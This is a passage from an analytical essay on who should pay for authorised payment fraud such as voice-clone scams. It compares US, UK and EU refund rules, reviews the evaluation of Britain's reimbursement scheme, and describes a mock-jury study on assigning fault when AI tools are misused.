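American law gives the mother little protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. If a thief takes her card or password, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes after that. But the Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else initiates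 without the consumer's authority. The mother initiated this transfer herself, so none of these limits applies. She might have used a wire transfer for so large a sum. Different rules cover wires, but they also leave the loss with a customer who authorised the payment.

The table assumes that she reports the fraud at once and was not grossly negligent.

| | She pays after a call in her daughter's voice | She pays after a call from her "bank" | She reveals her password and the thief makes the payment |
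|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £19,900 to £20,000 | £19,900 to £20,000 | All or nearly all of it |
| European Union | Usually nothing | Usually nothing now; €20,000 under the new rules | All or nearly all of it |
| United States | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, although some banks refund voluntarily | All but $50 at most |

One European mother could therefore get €20,000 while another who was equally careful got nothing, depending on whom the caller imitated. That seems arbitrary to the mothers. The best justification is based on who can prevent the fraud, since a bank has some control over its own telephone numbers and messages but none over a daughter's voice.

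### Who can prevent the fraud most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose one in 500 transfers of £20,000 to a new recipient is fraudulent, so the average loss is £40 per transfer. If the bank telephones each customer before releasing the money, the call costs it £12 and stops half of the frauds. The call saves £20 on average, so it is worth making. A bank that bears the losses will therefore call, but it has little reason to spend the £12 if the savings go to its customers.

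Under Britain's equal split, the customer's bank pays only half of each refund, so a £12 call saves it only £10 and it again has no financial reason to make the call. The argument for the split is that the receiving bank can take different precautions. It can notice that a student's account has just received £20,000 and is about to send it abroad, and it may be able to freeze the money for very little. A regulator could keep both incentives by making a bank that skipped a required check pay the whole refund.

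With hindsight, the mother could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone, by hanging up and calling her daughter. But she had to think of that while she was frightened, perhaps the only time in her life she would need to, whereas her bank deals with fraud every day and can spread the losses across all its customers. A large company like Arup, by contrast, can require a second person to approve big payments and to confirm them through a known number, which is a good reason to leave companies of its size out of these schemes.

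Telephone companies, online platforms and AI developers can also prevent some frauds. The new EU rules will require telephone and internet companies to take measures against faked numbers. Platforms that knowingly leave up fraudulent content will have to compensate banks that refund customers, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The platform rule would do little for the mother, who received a telephone call rather than responding to an advertisement.

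The developer of a voice-cloning service could require a live recording of the speaker's consent, which might cost less than any safeguard a bank could add. But the victim rarely knows which software the caller used.

The bank therefore seems the best choice to pay first. The victim can identify the bank, which has a record of the payment. The bank does not have to bear the loss in the end. The European court separated the refund from the question of who ultimately pays, and a legislature could do the same by letting banks recover refunds from a platform, telephone company or developer that failed to take a reasonable precaution.

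### What happened after Britain made banks pay

Britain's scheme has now run long enough to test some of the objections. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the scheme for the Payment Systems Regulator, found that the value of authorised scams was about 21 per cent, or £73 million, lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded, including losses from scams outside the scheme, rose from 54 to 65 per cent between the same two periods. For claims within the scheme, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded 88 per cent of losses, or £316 million, over the first 18 months.

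The scheme probably caused some of the fall. One firm that had not belonged to an earlier voluntary scheme said that its chief executive had led a review because of the new costs. It then began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming ones more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by no more than 23 per cent.

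That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve in the next even without a change in the law. The rules also took effect for every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It concluded only that the rules were at least partly responsible, but the Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole £73 million to them in its announcement.

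The evaluation found no sign that customers become less careful when they know they can get their money back, which is a common objection to reimbursement. Banks rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5 per cent because they concluded the customer had invented the fraud. However, banks said the caution exception was hard to use, so the low rejection rate does not prove that customers were careful. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, so it could not have made most of them less careful. Those who do know about it still have good reason to avoid scams, because 85 per cent of victims in a survey reported long-term effects.

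Critics also worry that banks will block honest payments. After the scheme began, scams accounted for about £116 of every £1 million sent by Faster Payments, so even an accurate filter may stop many more honest payments than fraudulent ones. A mother whose daughter really has been in an accident may need the money to arrive that afternoon. The evaluation found more delays, mainly for payments that banks considered risky and customers they considered vulnerable, but no clear sign that people used Faster Payments less. It did not count the honest payments that banks stopped or measure the harm caused by delays, so it does not settle the objection.

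The cost to everyone else looks modest so far. Banks paid out about as much in refunds as before, because there was less fraud to refund. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If they passed all of that on, each British adult would pay about £1 a year.

The gain is also modest. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million leaves £17 million to £29 million a year, and the true figure may be lower. Losses on international payments, which the scheme does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If fraudsters turned to those payments because of the scheme, and if scams not yet reported fell at the same rate as the rest, the scheme's net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme was worthwhile. It argues that fraud would probably have grown without the scheme,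 partly through criminals' use of AI, which is plausible but has not been measured.

Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) reports the complaint that the rules refund victims without stopping scams. The fall in losses is evidence against the strongest version of this complaint, that the rules prevent no scams at all. The complaint is more convincing about the companies the scheme leaves out, because many of these frauds begin on online platforms or by telephone, but only banks have to pay for them.

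Refunds also depend heavily on the victim's bank. After the scheme began, firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, although some of this variation reflects differences in record-keeping and in how many scams fell outside the rules. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. Two banks applying the same rule might therefore give the mother with £20,000 at stake different answers.

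### When jurors cannot blame the machine

If no refund scheme applies, a victim may have to sue someone for negligence, and in the United States a jury may decide how to divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four fictional cases involving AI and a loss of $100,000. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan that led to kidney damage, a leaked manuscript and deleted business records.

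In the kidnapping case, an obsessed fan uses a clone of an influencer's voice to make fake recordings of her crying for help, and shares them on a forum. He makes one with a company's AI tool and the rest with older software. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000 without calling his wife, though her phone has been on all day. The police find neither the scammer nor the money and cannot tell which recording he used. The couple sue the fan and the company.

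The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user of the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case, but did so less often in the kidnapping case than in those where the company had helped to cause the loss. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

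One juror in the manuscript case originally assigned 10 per cent of the responsibility to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI could not be a defendant, the juror lowered the company's share to 30 per cent, although it would have risen to 55 if the company had taken over its AI's share. The juror raised the user's share to 45 per cent and the author's to 25, so the author would lose an extra $15,000 in compensation.

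Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of their answers. In 71 of these (73 per cent), they moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim or the user, although the company could have absorbed it. The victim took some of it in 40 answers. But many jurors may have increased everyone's share in proportion, as American courts often do when one party cannot pay. If so, the victim or user took more than a proportional increase would have given them in only 27 per cent of the answers. The 73 per cent figure is the right one if a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee.

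A small change in a victim's share of the fault can determine whether they recover anything. In some American states, a victim who is 49 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover up to $51,000, but one who is 50 per cent at fault gets nothing. In a few states, even 1 per cent is enough to defeat a negligence claim. Nguyen and colleagues explained to some of the jurors either one of these rules or a rule about when one defendant must pay for another. They then gave these jurors a calculator showing who would pay what and asked them to divide the fault a final time.

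Only 10 of 258 answers moved across a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. Nine of the ten changes helped the victim. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and called this a "small adjustment", while another raised a victim's share from 33 to 50 per cent, which left him with nothing. Jurors who explained a change mentioned neither the rule nor the money. No single rule had a clear effect, but all four together moved outcomes slightly in victims' favour.

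These results suggest that a victim who believed a machine cannot rely on a jury's anger at the machine to make its company pay, or on the jury's sympathy to save a claim that a fault threshold would bar. If a jury found the mother 20 per cent at fault for not calling her daughter, she could recover at most $16,000 of her $20,000 in most states, and nothing in the strictest ones. The evidence is limited because the participants all had degrees and decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect at the strictest threshold, because few answers began close to it.

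The kidnapping case may also be too generous to victims, because jurors could not assign fault to the scammer. Many states let a jury assign fault to someone who is not in court. If a jury assigned the scammer 70 per cent of the fault, and each defendant had to pay only its own share, the couple could collect at most 30 per cent of their loss.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that any company or user who was careless with generative AI should be liable for everything the victim is entitled to recover, even if others were more at fault. This would help a victim when the other defendants have no money. It would not help when fault shifts to the victim or when the company did nothing wrong. In one group that judged the kidnapping, 44 of 52 answers assigned the company no fault. For frauds like this, a refund from the bank is much more useful than a better rule for dividing fault.

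### Evidence that would settle who should pay

Regulators would need to know where each fraud could have been stopped. For every claim, banks could record whom the fraudster imitated, whether by text, voice or video, how the fraudster first reached the victim, which warnings the victim saw and where the money went. Telephone companies and platforms could add what they knew about the number or account. If the same few platforms or receiving banks appeared repeatedly, there would be a strong case for making them pay more.

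Banks should also test their precautions on randomly chosen customers. The EU's new rules will normally impose a four-hour wait before a customer's higher spending limit takes effect. A regulator could test a similar wait for large payments to new recipients. Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments of £20,000 were fraudulent without the wait, and 100 of another 100,000 were fraudulent with it. The wait would have prevented £2 million of fraud while delaying about 99,900 honest payments. It would be worthwhile if the average honest customer would pay less than about £20 to avoid it. Researchers could estimate this amount by letting customers choose between an immediate transfer and a small payment for waiting.

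A simpler experiment could test whether refunds make people careless. Since most British consumers do not know about the scheme, banks could tell a random half of their customers about it and count how many in each half fell for a scam over the next two years. It would need to run that long because victims of investment fraud take about 18 months on average to report it. If the informed customers lost noticeably more, the regulator could raise the £100 deduction for people who are not vulnerable. If they did not, the case for leaving the mother to bear her own loss would be much weaker.
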